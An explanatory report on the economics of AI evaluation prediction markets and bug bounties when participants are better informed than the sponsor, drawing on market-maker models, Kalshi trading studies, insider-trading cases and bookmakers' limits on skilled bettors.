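# Designing AI evaluation markets and bounties for participants who know more than the organiser

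## Who knows more than the house, and why it matters

AI evaluation markets and bounties are ways of paying outsiders for what they know about AI systems. In a market, people buy and sell contracts whose payoff depends on some fact, such as which company has the best model at the end of the month. In a bounty, an organisation promises money to anyone who sends a valid report of a flaw. Both resemble older practices in bookmaking, share dealing and software security, where people have long had to deal with customers who may know more than they do.

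Kalshi and Polymarket, two large public prediction markets, list contracts on which laboratory will have the top AI model on a given date. The head of the forecasting company FutureSearch, writing in Asterisk (2026), put the trading on such questions at $25 million. Contracts on AI risk pay if some harm, or some step towards it, happens before a deadline. Jailbreak bounties pay people who get past a model's safeguards, and red-teaming contests invite many outsiders to look for failures in an AI system, usually for prizes.

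Gamblers call the bookmaker or casino "the house". Here the term means anyone who offers the price or the reward, whether a bookmaker, a market maker, or the sponsor of a market or bounty. An informed participant is someone who knows more than the house about the matter at stake, and an uninformed participant is someone who trades or bets without that knowledge.

### Who pays when the house is wrong

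A bookmaker takes bets at odds it sets. With decimal odds, a winning bet returns the stake multiplied by the odds, and the bookmaker keeps the stake of a losing one. If a team has a 70% chance of winning, the fair odds are 1/0.7, or about 1.43, at which bettors would break even on average. Bookmakers offer lower odds. In an example from the economist Karl Whelan's *The Economics of How Bookmakers Set Odds*, the team's keenest supporters think its chance is 80%, so they accept odds of 1.25. On average they get back 0.7 × 1.25, or 87.5 cents, for each dollar they bet, and the bookmaker keeps the rest.

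Levitt (2004), in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, found that sports bookmakers take large positions on the results of games instead of matching bettors on one side with bettors on the other. They profit because they predict games better than their customers do, so a customer who predicts better than the bookmaker takes the bookmaker's own money.

A market maker stands ready to buy and sell an asset, such as a share, so that people who want to trade need not wait for each other. It sells at one price (the ask) and buys at a lower one (the bid), and the gap between them is the spread. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that a spread appears even when the market maker has no operating costs and competition has removed all profit. The market maker loses money to people who trade because they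 know something it doesn't, and it uses the spread to recover those losses from everyone else, a little on each trade. The financial analyst Jack Treynor, writing under the pen name Walter Bagehot, had made the point in 1971. In a passage quoted in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022), he wrote that to survive, a market maker must gain more from people who trade because they need cash or have some to invest than it loses to people with information.

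A prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, call this a "winner-take-all" contract. Most exchanges list it with a "No" contract that pays $1 if the event does not happen. People commonly read a "Yes" price of $0.60 as a 60% chance that the event will happen, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains.

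On an exchange like Kalshi, traders bet against each other rather than against the company itself. One trader, the maker, posts an offer, and another, the taker, accepts it. Together they put up the dollar that the contract pays, and one of them gets it. One trader's loss is therefore another's gain, less the exchange's fee. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates these exchanges, and its proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), contrasts them with sports gambling, where the betting company controls the odds.

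That does not make the losses small. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts that closed by April 2025 and found that people who bought at under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. The average return across contracts was about minus 20%. (That figure counts a 5-cent contract as heavily as a 95-cent one. Weighted by dollars, the two sides together can lose only the fees.)

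A bug bounty works differently because the participant stakes no money. The sponsor, usually a software company or project, promises a reward for a valid report of a flaw, and the finder risks working for hours without being paid. If the report is good, the sponsor pays and gets what it wanted. The sponsor loses when it pays more than the report was worth, or when its staff spend too much time on triage, the work of checking whether each report is valid, new and serious.

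### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Economists name two ways an open offer can go wrong. The first, adverse selection, means that the people who accept the offer are mostly those who gain the most from it at the expense of whoever made it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard example of used cars. Owners know whether their cars are good but buyers don't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price, and the owners of good cars would rather keep them than sell at that price.

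Akerlof's numerical version has a harsher result than the story, because no cars sell at all. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. If everyone could see the quality, every car could sell at a price that benefits both sides. If buyers can't see it and the price is 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which makes them worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average quality drops to 0.375, worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody buys.

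A house that sells event contracts has the same problem. Suppose it sells "Yes" contracts at 60 cents on an event that has a 60% chance of happening, as far as anyone without special knowledge can tell. It breaks even, on average, on uninformed buyers. But it loses 40 cents on each contract it sells to someone who knows the event will happen, and people who know it won't happen don't offset that loss, because they never buy "Yes".

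*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) examined 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found clear signs of more informed trading in markets about one person or company than in markets about inflation or share indices. The paper opens with a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, fraternity members bought "No", and the "Yes" price fell from about 70 cents to 30.

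Traders who post offers earned more in markets where insiders are active (1.91 cents per contract) than in broad markets (0.82 cents), although Akerlof's logic implies they should have left. Bartlett and O'Hara attribute this to other traders consistently overpaying for "Yes", most of all on the questions where insiders are active. The money these optimists overpaid covered the losses to insiders. A narrow technical question about an AI system may attract few optimists, and someone else would then have to cover those losses.

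The other problem is moral hazard, where a participant can gain by changing the outcome as well as by predicting it. The term comes from insurance. Arrow wrote in *Uncertainty and Medical Care* (1963) that the insured event should be outside the insured person's control, but that in real life it never completely is. A homeowner can make a fire more likely through carelessness, or start one deliberately. With medical insurance, the patient and the doctor both influence the size of the bill.

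Insurers respond by leaving part of the cost with the patient and by relying on the doctor to certify that a treatment is necessary. Arrow thought the second check was far from perfect because nobody was controlling the doctors. Markets and bounties also rely on a person or system to judge which contracts pay out or which reports are valid, and that judge may be open to influence too.

### Knowing, changing and faking

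An informed participant may hold any of three advantages, and they call for different defences.

The simplest advantage is already knowing the answer. An employee of an AI laboratory who has seen the launch calendar can bet on a release date at no risk. OpenAI dismissed an employee over the use of confidential information in prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which relays reporting by Wired from February 2026. The same article describes 13 accounts with no earlier activity, all opened within 40 hours of the announcement of the company's web browser, that together bet $309,486 on its launch date. The timing suggests inside knowledge but doesn't identify the bettors. People who trade against insiders lose money, but the insiders' bets move the price closer to the truth.

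For anyone who wants to learn from the price, a trader who can change the outcome is worse than one who only knows it. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI settle on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. A trader who holds contracts on one model can also vote for it. If enough votes are cast this way, the price may predict the leaderboard perfectly without showing which model is better.

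The loss also falls on a different party. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a trader who can push the asset price on which a contract settles. In that model, the market maker who sells to the manipulator charges nothing extra and is not harmed. The ordinary contract buyer bears the loss, and may never trade with the manipulator or know that the underlying market exists. A house that watches only its own accounts could miss the problem entirely.

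A participant who neither knows of a flaw nor creates one can still fake the evidence by sending in a convincing report that one exists. The curl project, which makes a free program for transferring data over the internet, ended its bounty in January 2026. It blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

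Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes both what the cheated buyer loses and the honest trade that disappears because buyers stop trusting anyone. Curl, for example, still welcomes valid reports but no longer pays the people who send them.

The three can overlap in one person. Kalshi has penalised a political candidate for betting on his own race, and a candidate both knows things about the campaign and can change the result. A manager who sets a model's release date likewise knows the date and can change it, while a junior engineer who has heard the date only knows it. An evaluator might reasonably want the engineer's trades but refuse the manager's.

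A larger reward attracts more people who know something, but it also gives people more reason to stuff a ballot or invent a bug. Reward size alone therefore will not separate informed participants from dishonest ones, so an evaluator has to decide how much to pay together with how it will check what it is paying for.

### Profit and information

Whelan writes, "Bookmakers are not seeking truth, they are seeking profits." To a bookmaker, then, a well-informed customer is only a cost, and it makes sense to offer worse odds, take smaller bets, or turn the customer away.

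An evaluator, such as a laboratory's safety team or a public institute, wants people who know more than it does to trade. Suppose it sponsors a market on whether a model will fail a safety test. A trader who already knows that the model will fail buys 1,000 "Yes" contracts at an average of 70 cents. The evaluator takes in $700, later pays out $1,000, and loses $300. In return, the rising price warns it of the failure before anyone runs the test. A bookmaker would get no such benefit from the same loss. Bettors in such markets expect to be paid for their information, and Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, calls them its "suppliers", according to Asterisk.

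The theory of ordinary markets gives some support to this view. Glosten and Milgrom found that if there are too many insiders, or they know too much, there may be no pair of bid and ask prices at which a market maker can break even. Trading then stops, and since the insiders' knowledge reached everyone else through trading, it stays private. The market stays shut until the insiders leave or the news gets out some other way. Glosten and Milgrom observed that everyone could be better off if the market maker had to accept losses on some trades and could recover them on others. An evaluator can accept losses without recovering them because, unlike a share dealer, it has a use for the information and a budget to pay for it.

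However, a loss to an informed participant is worthwhile only if the information gained is worth the money. In 2025 Shayne Coplan, the chief executive of Polymarket, praised the site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". In the browser bets, the public could learn only the launch date of a web browser, at most 40 hours early, and the traders who stood to lose money for it had not set out to buy information. A month's warning that a model's safeguards do not work would be worth far more to the company about to release the model, and the company could sensibly budget for a much larger loss in exchange for that warning.

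## Setting a price when some traders are informed

A house willing to lose some money to informed traders still has to choose a price. It can't tell whether an arriving customer is informed, but if it can estimate how many of its customers are, it can work out the prices at which it breaks even.

### The break-even spread

A contract pays $1 if an event happens. The house and the uninformed traders believe the event has probability p. Traders arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells one contract. A share m of them know the outcome, so they buy if the event will happen and sell if it won't. The others are uninformed and equally likely to buy or sell. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* describes Glosten and Milgrom's model in this form, with a fixed fraction of informed traders.

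Suppose the next trader wants to buy. If the event will happen, all the informed traders and half of the others are buyers, so the chance of a buy order is m + (1 − m)/2, which equals (1 + m)/2. If the event won't happen, only uninformed traders buy, and the chance is (1 − m)/2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance of the event once somebody has asked to buy:

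p(1 + m) / [p(1 + m) + (1 − p)(1 − m)]

The house charges exactly this, because it is what the contract is worth on average when a buyer turns up. Tidying the bottom line gives the ask, and the same steps for a seller give the bid:

ask = p(1 + m) / (1 + m(2p − 1))

bid = p(1 − m) / (1 − m(2p − 1))

Glosten and Milgrom describe these as prices the market maker does not regret, because each price already allows for what the market maker learns from an order at that price.

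With p at 50% and m at 10%, the ask is 55 cents and the bid is 45 cents. To check that the house breaks even, imagine 1,000 arrivals. Of the 900 uninformed traders, 450 buy at 55 cents a contract worth 50 cents on average, so the house gains $22.50. The 100 informed traders buy only if the event will happen, so on average 50 buy. The house loses 45 cents to each, or $22.50 in total.

Contracts on unlikely events, or long shots, need a narrower spread in cents but a much wider one as a proportion of the price:

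| Chance of the event | Informed share | Bid | Ask | Spread | Spread as a share of fair price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 45.0¢ | 55.0¢ | 10.0¢ | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 40.0¢ | 60.0¢ | 20.0¢ | 40% |
| 10% | 20% | 6.9¢ | 14.3¢ | 7.4¢ | 74% |
| 2% | 20% | 1.3¢ | 3.0¢ | 1.6¢ | 81% |

The house collects only a few cents for a long shot but owes a full dollar if the buyer was right. To cover that risk, it has to charge 43% more than the fair price at a 10% chance, compared with 20% more at even odds. An uninformed person who buys long shots therefore loses a larger share of each dollar, even though nobody has misjudged the odds.

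### Learning from orders

After each trade, the house starts again from its new estimate. A purchase multiplies the odds of the event by (1 + m)/(1 − m), and a sale divides them by the same amount. With m at 10%, that factor is about 1.22, so one order changes the estimate only slightly. If purchases outnumber sales by ten, the estimate rises from 50% to 88%. When the event is going to happen, about 55 of every 100 orders are purchases, so it takes roughly 100 orders for purchases to lead by ten.

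Glosten and Milgrom proved that the market maker's and insiders' estimates converge in this way as trading goes on, provided that buying and selling stay reasonably balanced. The spread shrinks as the estimates converge. Glosten and Milgrom also found a way to tell this kind of spread from one that only covers the market maker's running costs. Prices bounce between the bid and the ask when the spread only covers costs, but not when it comes from informed trading, because each trade then changes what the market maker believes.

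In a related test on Kalshi, Bartlett and O'Hara split the effect of orders on prices into a lasting part and a part that reverses. The reversing part was statistically significant in only 7% of markets, which is consistent with orders carrying information. The way Kalshi's market makers trade may also partly explain the result. Share dealers adjust their prices to shed unwanted positions, and those adjustments later reverse, whereas Kalshi's makers usually hold their contracts to the end and so have less reason to make such adjustments.

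### When the uninformed leave

The formulas assume that uninformed traders will pay whatever spread they face. Treynor wrote in the 1971 article on market makers that a larger spread reduces losses to informed traders and brings in more from everyone else. It brings in more from uninformed traders only if they keep trading.

Suppose again that the event has a 50% chance and that 1,000 people arrive, but now 200 of them are informed. About 400 uninformed people would like to buy, and the most they will pay varies evenly between 50 and 70 cents. The house would break even at an ask of 60 cents if they all bought, but half of them won't pay that much. The house earns 10 cents from each of the remaining 200, or $20, and loses 40 cents to each of 100 informed buyers, or $40. Raising the ask to 65 cents leaves 100 uninformed buyers, who bring in $15, while the informed buyers cost the house $35.

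No other price works either. The house never earns more than $20 in total from uninformed traders, loses at least $30 to informed traders at any price up to 70 cents, and sells only to informed traders above 70 cents. With 100 informed traders instead of 200, the house could have broken even at an ask of about 57.6 cents. In this example the market works until a little over 11% of arrivals are informed, and beyond that no price lets the house break even.

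Glosten and Milgrom showed that informed trading can't shut a market down if uninformed traders ignore the price. Many people who trade shares nearly do, because they have a pension to invest or a bill to pay. Few people have such a reason to buy a contract on whether a celebrity will attend a football game. Bartlett and O'Hara argue that the uninformed traders in prediction markets are mostly what Treynor called "quasi-informed": they have an opinion about the outcome and wrongly think they know something. A market that depends on such people needs questions on which many people hold opinions.

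### Hiding among other orders

When every trade is for a single contract, an insider can't choose how much to buy. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) lets the insider make that choice. In its model, one insider knows what an asset will be worth, while noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers see only the total of all these orders and set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that total.

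The asset's value and the noise traders' total order are both normally distributed. The market makers raise the price by a fixed amount, λ, for each unit of net buying. The insider knows this and must weigh buying more units against paying a higher price for all of them. If the asset is worth v and its price with no net buying is p₀, the insider's expected profit from buying x units is (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is greatest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ).

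The market makers, for their part, choose λ so that the price is right on average, given how the insider behaves. Only one value satisfies both sides:

λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ)

Here σᵥ is the standard deviation of the asset's value, which measures how much the insider might know that others don't, and σᵤ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order. A given order moves the price more when the insider might know more, and less when the noise traders' total order varies more.

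Suppose a share has an expected value of $50 with a standard deviation of $10, and net orders from noise traders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Then λ is half a cent per share. An insider who knows the share is worth $60 buys 1,000 shares, which pushes the price to $55 on average, and makes about $5,000. Buying more would reduce the insider's total profit because it would raise the price of every share bought. Market makers can't tell that an insider is buying because net buying of 1,000 shares could easily have come from the noise traders, who in Kyle's words provide "camouflage".

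On average, the price moves half way to the true value. It also removes half of the uncertainty about that value, measured by variance (the square of the standard deviation). If trading continues through many small rounds, the insider buys gradually, information enters the price at a steady rate, and the price contains all of it by the end. Someone who reads the price halfway through would still be missing half of what the insider knows. An insider with no competitors profits by trading slowly, which is awkward for a sponsor hoping for an early warning.

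Doubling the number of uninformed orders halves λ. The insider in the example then buys 2,000 shares, the price still goes to $55, and the profit doubles to $10,000. The extra uninformed trading makes the information worth more without hiding it any better. According to *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information*, an insider can make more money in a widely held, frequently traded stock. The same applies to honest research. If finding out the true value costs $7,000, nobody will do it in the smaller market, but someone might in the larger one.

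### Why experts need someone else's money

If an evaluator invites only experts and leaves out everyone who might lose money to them, the market may have no trades. This follows from a theorem that Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982.

Suppose a group of traders start with the same beliefs, do not enjoy risk, and have already made every trade that would benefit them. Each then receives private information. If a proposed trade is acceptable to all of them, and that fact is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), none of them can expect to gain from the trade. If they dislike risk even slightly, they won't trade.

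For example, two engineers might each have seen different test results for the same model. One offers to buy "Yes" at 60 cents on the model failing a further test. The other is tempted to sell, but wonders why a colleague who has seen other results wants to buy. If the second engineer agrees to sell, the buyer has the same reason to worry. Neither wants to trade with the other, though each would gladly trade with someone who had seen none of the results.

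Glosten and Milgrom ran into this problem when building their model. They had to give their traders different needs for cash, because otherwise the theorem implies a spread so wide that nobody would trade.

A sponsor can solve the problem by putting in money it expects to lose. It might offer to buy or sell up to 1,000 "Yes" contracts at 50 cents each. An engineer who thinks the model has a 70% chance of failing can expect to make 20 cents on each contract, and doesn't need to find a colleague who is wrong. The sponsor can lose at most $500, and it learns which way the engineer bet. The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), an automated market maker, spreads this kind of subsidy over the whole range of prices.

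Experts sometimes bet against each other without a subsidy. They may enjoy it, or each may have more faith in their own judgement than the other's record justifies. A sponsor that relied on this would be relying on some of its experts to be overconfident, and those experts would stop trading once they noticed they were losing.

### Bookmaker odds with insiders

Bookmakers usually quote odds for each outcome rather than separate buying and selling prices. In papers published in 1991 and 1992, the economist Hyun Song Shin worked out how a bookmaker should set those odds when some bettors know who will win. As Bartlett and O'Hara describe the model, the bookmaker is uninformed but has the power to set prices, and it withdraws if there are too many insiders.

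Dividing 1 by the decimal odds on an outcome gives its price. Odds of 4.00 become a price of 0.25, which is what a bettor pays to receive $1 if the bet wins. A bookmaker's prices for all the outcomes of an event add up to more than 1, and the excess is its margin.

Let z be the share of betting money that comes from insiders. They always back the winner. The uninformed spread their money over the outcomes in proportion to the true probabilities. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and wins, then a share z + (1 − z)pᵢ of all the money was on it, and the bookmaker has to pay that amount divided by the price πᵢ. Competition for the right to take the bets holds the bookmaker's expected profit at zero, but whoever wins that right decides how to divide the margin between the outcomes. Minimising the expected payout, for a given total of prices Π, leads to

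πᵢ² / Π = z pᵢ + (1 − z) pᵢ²

An outsider who sees the prices can solve this for the probability:

pᵢ = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)πᵢ²/Π) − z] / [2(1 − z)]

The value of z is the one that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so it comes out of the same calculation.

Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.25 on a favourite and 4.00 on an underdog. The prices are 0.80 and 0.25, which add up to 1.05. Shin's formula gives probabilities of 77.5% and 22.5%, with z at about 5.1%. With only two outcomes, subtracting half of the excess over 1 from each price gives the same probabilities. Dividing each price by 1.05 would give the underdog 23.8%, which is too high if Shin's model is right.

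At those odds, a bet on the favourite loses 3.1% on average, while a bet on the underdog loses 10%. Bettors have long got worse value from long shots than from favourites, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. Shin's model explains this without assuming that bettors make mistakes. The bookmaker charges more for long shots because an insider who backs one costs the bookmaker the most.

The 5.1% is an unreliable count of insiders because the formula attributes the bookmaker's whole margin to them. The margin also has to cover staff and taxes, and customers may simply like long shots. Bartlett and O'Hara point out that researchers cannot use the formula on Kalshi's trade records, because the "Yes" and "No" prices in each recorded trade add up to exactly $1 and leave no excess to analyse.

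### Who makes money on Kalshi

Kalshi does record which trader posted each offer (the maker) and which accepted it (the taker), so Bürgi and colleagues could compare the two groups. They collected 313,972 prices at 24-hour intervals over each contract's last ten days, excluding contracts with less than $1,000 of trading or a final spread above 20 cents. Takers lost 31.46% on average after fees, and makers lost 9.64%, again counting cheap and expensive contracts equally. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%, though with a standard deviation of 33%.

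To explain the results, Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which nobody has inside information. People with the most extreme opinions accept offers immediately (takers), while those with milder opinions post offers and wait for a better price (makers). This alone makes takers do worse than makers, but it wrongly predicts that makers earn their best returns on cheap contracts. The model matches the data only if traders also misjudge probabilities slightly. In their version, traders on average think an event with a 10% chance has a 13.6% chance. The long-shot bias on Kalshi could therefore come from ordinary misjudgement, without the insiders in Shin's model.

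Makers' returns do not prove that informed traders are harmless to them. Bartlett and O'Hara calculated how wide the spread would have to be if it were makers' only protection. At a price of 50 cents with 20% of takers informed, a maker would need to charge 10 cents above the fair price, which matches the table above. On Kalshi, the actual figure averages about 3 cents, enough to cover the losses if 6% of takers were informed.

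The low figure matters because Kalshi's makers mostly keep their contracts until settlement. A share dealer who sells to an insider may lose a few cents before buying the shares back. A maker who sells "Yes" at 57 cents to someone who knows the event will happen loses 43 cents. In markets about one person or company, makers won on 63.4% of contracts, earning 16.34 cents on each, and lost 23.13 cents on each of the others. They came out ahead because takers kept overpaying for "Yes". In these markets, contracts with prices in the forties paid out only 37% of the time. (The calculation leaves out fees and assumes that makers held every contract to the end.)

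In the market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl, makers made $29,274 in total, even though the fraternity members knew the answer. But they lost $85,407 during Netflix's January 2026 earnings call, in the market on whether the company would say "Warner Bros". One of its chief executives said "Warner Brothers", and the "Yes" price rose. Kalshi's public rules required the exact phrase, however, so traders who had read them carefully bought "No", and the "Yes" price fell from about 90 cents to below 40 over 40 minutes.

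If "Yes" is so overpriced, a trader might earn more by only selling it, but at greater risk. Bartlett and O'Hara found that in markets about one person or company, makers earned $9.91 million from selling "Yes", more than twice the $4.58 million they earned on all their trades there. The results of selling alone also varied more than three times as much from market to market, and in the fifth of markets where it did worst, the event always happened. Makers who also bought "Yes" from wrongly pessimistic takers had some protection in those markets.

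Makers can also watch for one-sided trading, which sometimes predicts losses. Bartlett and O'Hara divided the trading in each market into blocks of $500 and measured how one-sided the previous 20 blocks had been, looking only at prices between 30 and 70 cents. In markets about one person or company, makers earned an average of $41 per block when the previous trading had been most balanced, and lost an average of $12 when it had been most one-sided. In markets on subjects such as inflation and share indices, one-sided trading did not predict makers' earnings. A maker that sees orders pile up on one side can withdraw its offers. An evaluator might instead keep its offers open, since those orders may be the warning it set up the market to get.

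Makers' advantage may depend on who else is trading. The American Prospect cites an analysis that found Kalshi's takers lost an average of 1.12% per trade and makers gained as much, but in the exchange's early days takers gained and makers lost. Similarly, Bartlett and O'Hara found that takers in markets about one person or company started choosing the wrong side unusually often only in late 2024, shortly before trading on Kalshi grew rapidly. A small new market on AI evaluations might resemble early Kalshi more than Kalshi now.

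### A simulation in which informed traders help

In the textbook model, the spread widens as the number of informed traders grows, until there is eventually no market, and the market maker's profit stays at zero throughout. But in a computer simulation reported in *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026) found that market makers tended to earn more as the share of informed trading rose.

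The researchers trained four kinds of software market maker by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The programs differed in how much risk they would take and whether they received a rough signal of the asset's true value. That value moved randomly. Simulated takers sent orders in bursts, with each order making others more likely. The researchers varied the share of order flow that was informed, meaning that it tended to buy when the price was below the true value and sell when it was above. They then ran the trained programs through 400 separate trading sessions.

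The four programs' combined wealth generally rose with the share of order flow that was informed. When the true value moved slowly, their average final wealth added up to −1.18 in the simulation's units with 1% informed, 4.49 with 5% and 14.92 with 90%. The trend was less regular when the true value moved faster, with totals of −7.95 at 1% informed, 6.76 at 10%, 2.69 at 99% and 12.82 at 100%. The upward trend also appeared in tests where conditions changed during a session, although the more cautious program sometimes did worse as informed trading rose.

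The programs earned more because prices were more accurate, not because they widened their spreads, which had almost no relation to the share of informed trading. With few informed orders, a burst of uninformed ones could push the price well away from the true value. When the price later snapped back, the programs had bought too high or sold too low. When 95% of trading was informed, the price rarely strayed from the true value by more than a tick or two (a tick is the smallest possible price step), and the programs held smaller positions.

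In Glosten and Milgrom's model, informed traders also correct the price, but the market maker knows exactly what each order implies and is never misled by a burst of noise. The software market makers in the simulation had to learn from experience, as a real sponsor probably would. The simulation therefore shows, as the model does not, that informed traders can protect a market maker from its own mistakes.

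This may not carry over well to a market on AI evaluations. The simulated takers send fewer orders when the spread widens, but informed and uninformed orders fall at the same rate, so a wide spread never leaves the market maker facing only informed traders, as it can in Glosten and Milgrom's model. Informed takers also trade when the price is exactly right, paying the spread with nothing to gain. The exchange also pays the programs a small amount each time someone accepts their offers, so some of their income is a subsidy.

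The information also differs. In the simulation, informed traders respond to a value that keeps moving, and a market maker can usually get out of a bad trade a few ticks later. In a contract on whether a model will fail one particular test, a single engineer may know the answer from the start. A sponsor that sells to that engineer at 57 cents and holds the position to settlement loses 43 cents, however many other informed traders arrive afterwards.

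## How bookmakers limit skilled customers

A market maker that can't tell its customers apart has to charge all of them to cover its losses to the few who are informed. An online bookmaker can see the betting history on each customer's account, so it can show everyone the same odds but let some customers bet far less than others.

### Why a bookmaker needs limits

Bookmakers carry risk themselves, as Levitt found, and they change their prices rarely and by small amounts. A skilled customer can therefore cost them money. Many people, including economists, have believed that bookmakers adjust their odds until the losing bets cover the winning ones whatever the result. If they did, other customers would pay for the skilled customer's winnings.

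Whelan's *The Balanced Book Myth* gives more direct evidence. Jay Kornegay, who for many years ran one of the best-known sportsbooks in Las Vegas, said that probably none of a day's games had balanced betting. DraftKings, the second-largest US sportsbook, publishes how much money is on each side, and the split is seldom close to even. In *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, the economist Koleman Strumpf studied the records of six New York bookmakers arrested between 1995 and 2000. One large bookmaker often won or lost $100,000 in a day on about $500,000 of bets.

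Bookmakers accept this risk because it raises their average profit. Suppose two teams have equal chances, but 70% of the money goes on the more popular one. At odds of 1.91 on each team, the bookmaker keeps 4.5% of all the money on average. If it offers 1.80 on the popular team and 2.00 on the other, and people bet as before, it keeps on average 10% of the money bet on the popular team and none of the rest, or 7% overall.

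The less popular team is now available at exactly fair odds, so the bookmaker has no margin to cover a mistake. If that team's real chance is 52%, anyone who backs it makes 4% on average. *How Do Markets Function?* (Levitt, 2003) found little evidence that any bettors on American football could systematically beat the bookmaker, even at distorted prices. Still, a few such customers could cost the bookmaker a lot of money if they could bet as much as they liked.

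### How bookmakers recognise skill

Profit is a poor guide to skill. A customer who wins 52.5% of bets at odds of 2.00 makes an average profit of 5% per bet, but has about a 27% chance of being behind after 100 bets. Many unskilled customers will be ahead after the same number.

Bookmakers get a quicker answer from the closing price, the odds just before the event starts. A customer who bets at 2.10 when the odds close at 1.90 got about 10% more than the closing price offered. Bookmakers call this difference closing line value. It is a good measure because closing odds are very accurate. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, compared the average closing odds for 479,440 football matches with the results. After they grouped matches by odds and allowed for the bookmakers' margin, the odds almost perfectly predicted how often teams won.

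A customer who regularly beats the closing price probably knows something, though anyone can do it once by luck. To beat it, the customer has to bet before the price moves. Betting on obscure markets is another sign, because pricing mistakes last longer where few people bet and the bookmaker has less reason to study the market. According to Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*, BetMGM warned customers that betting on "low-volume or unusual markets" could lead to limits, while FanDuel cited "pricing inefficiencies and/or market timing".

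Some customers win without being good at predicting sport. Slides by the consultant Dustin Gouker in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Materials 9.30.25 OPEN* (2025) list several of their methods among the reasons bookmakers limit customers. In arbitrage, a bettor backs every outcome at different bookmakers whose odds differ enough to guarantee a profit. In courtsiding, someone at the venue bets before the bookmaker's data feed catches up with the play. Bookmakers also look for automated betting and groups that bet together.

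The commission that regulates betting in Massachusetts asked bookmakers for data on individual customers. Its staff found that customers who consistently beat the closing price were more likely to have lower limits, while those who didn't were more likely to have higher ones. Bookmakers were also far more likely to treat customers with raised limits as VIPs. Six months later, most customers' limits were unchanged, even where their performance against the closing price had changed substantially.

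### Stake factors, delays and closed accounts

A stake factor sets a customer's largest bet as a fraction of the normal maximum. Vixio's *Massachusetts Regulators Question Wager Limits Imposed By Sportsbooks* gives a regulator's example of a customer who tries to bet $1,000 but is allowed to bet only $20. If $1,000 is the normal maximum, the stake factor is 0.02. A customer with a factor of zero still has an account but can't bet.

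A bookmaker can also delay a bet while an employee reviews it, which gives the odds time to change. It can stop sending a customer free bets and other promotions, bar the customer from some markets, or close the account.

The best figures come from Great Britain. Rhodes (2025), head of the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, reported in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators* on 14.9 million accounts used in 2024. Bookmakers had restricted 4.31% of them for commercial reasons. They had applied a stake factor to 2.68% and closed 2.23%. These groups overlap, apparently because bookmakers often use a stake factor to reduce a customer's stakes before closing the account. Bookmakers had withdrawn betting from 0.83% of accounts without formally closing them, and barred 0.25% from particular markets.

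In Massachusetts, 0.64% of accounts had reduced limits in December 2024. The denominators probably differ, since the British figures cover accounts in use during the year, while Massachusetts asked about everyone registered. Where bookmakers did reduce stakes, they were severe in both places:

| Largest bet allowed, compared with normal | Great Britain | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 1% | 22.4% | 12.7% |
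| About 1% to 49% | 65.7% | 69.5% |
| 50% or more | 13.5% | 17.7% |

(The British column adds up to more than 100% because some bookmakers counted an account twice.)

About 46.78% of the restricted British accounts were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. Those shares imply that bookmakers had restricted about 8% of profitable accounts and 3% of losing ones. Most winners kept their normal limits, perhaps because they bet small amounts or had only been lucky. More than half of the restricted accounts were losing money, as one would expect if bookmakers judge how people bet as well as whether they win.

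Bookmakers restrict keen bettors much more often than the official national figure suggests. The Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* reports that 31.8% of respondents to the newspaper's survey said a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts in the past year. The newspaper's readers are unusually serious about betting, and many probably hold several accounts, so both figures can be right.

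### The duty to give reasons

Massachusetts is the first US state to regulate these limits. Its rule, in force since June 1, 2026, lets bookmakers limit anyone but requires them to tell the customer within 48 hours, give a specific reason and name the markets affected. One bookmaker had proposed giving the reason as "due to a business decision", which a commissioner called "kind of offensive". Bookmakers must also explain old limits and send a new notice after each further cut (Edelstein, 2026, *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why*).

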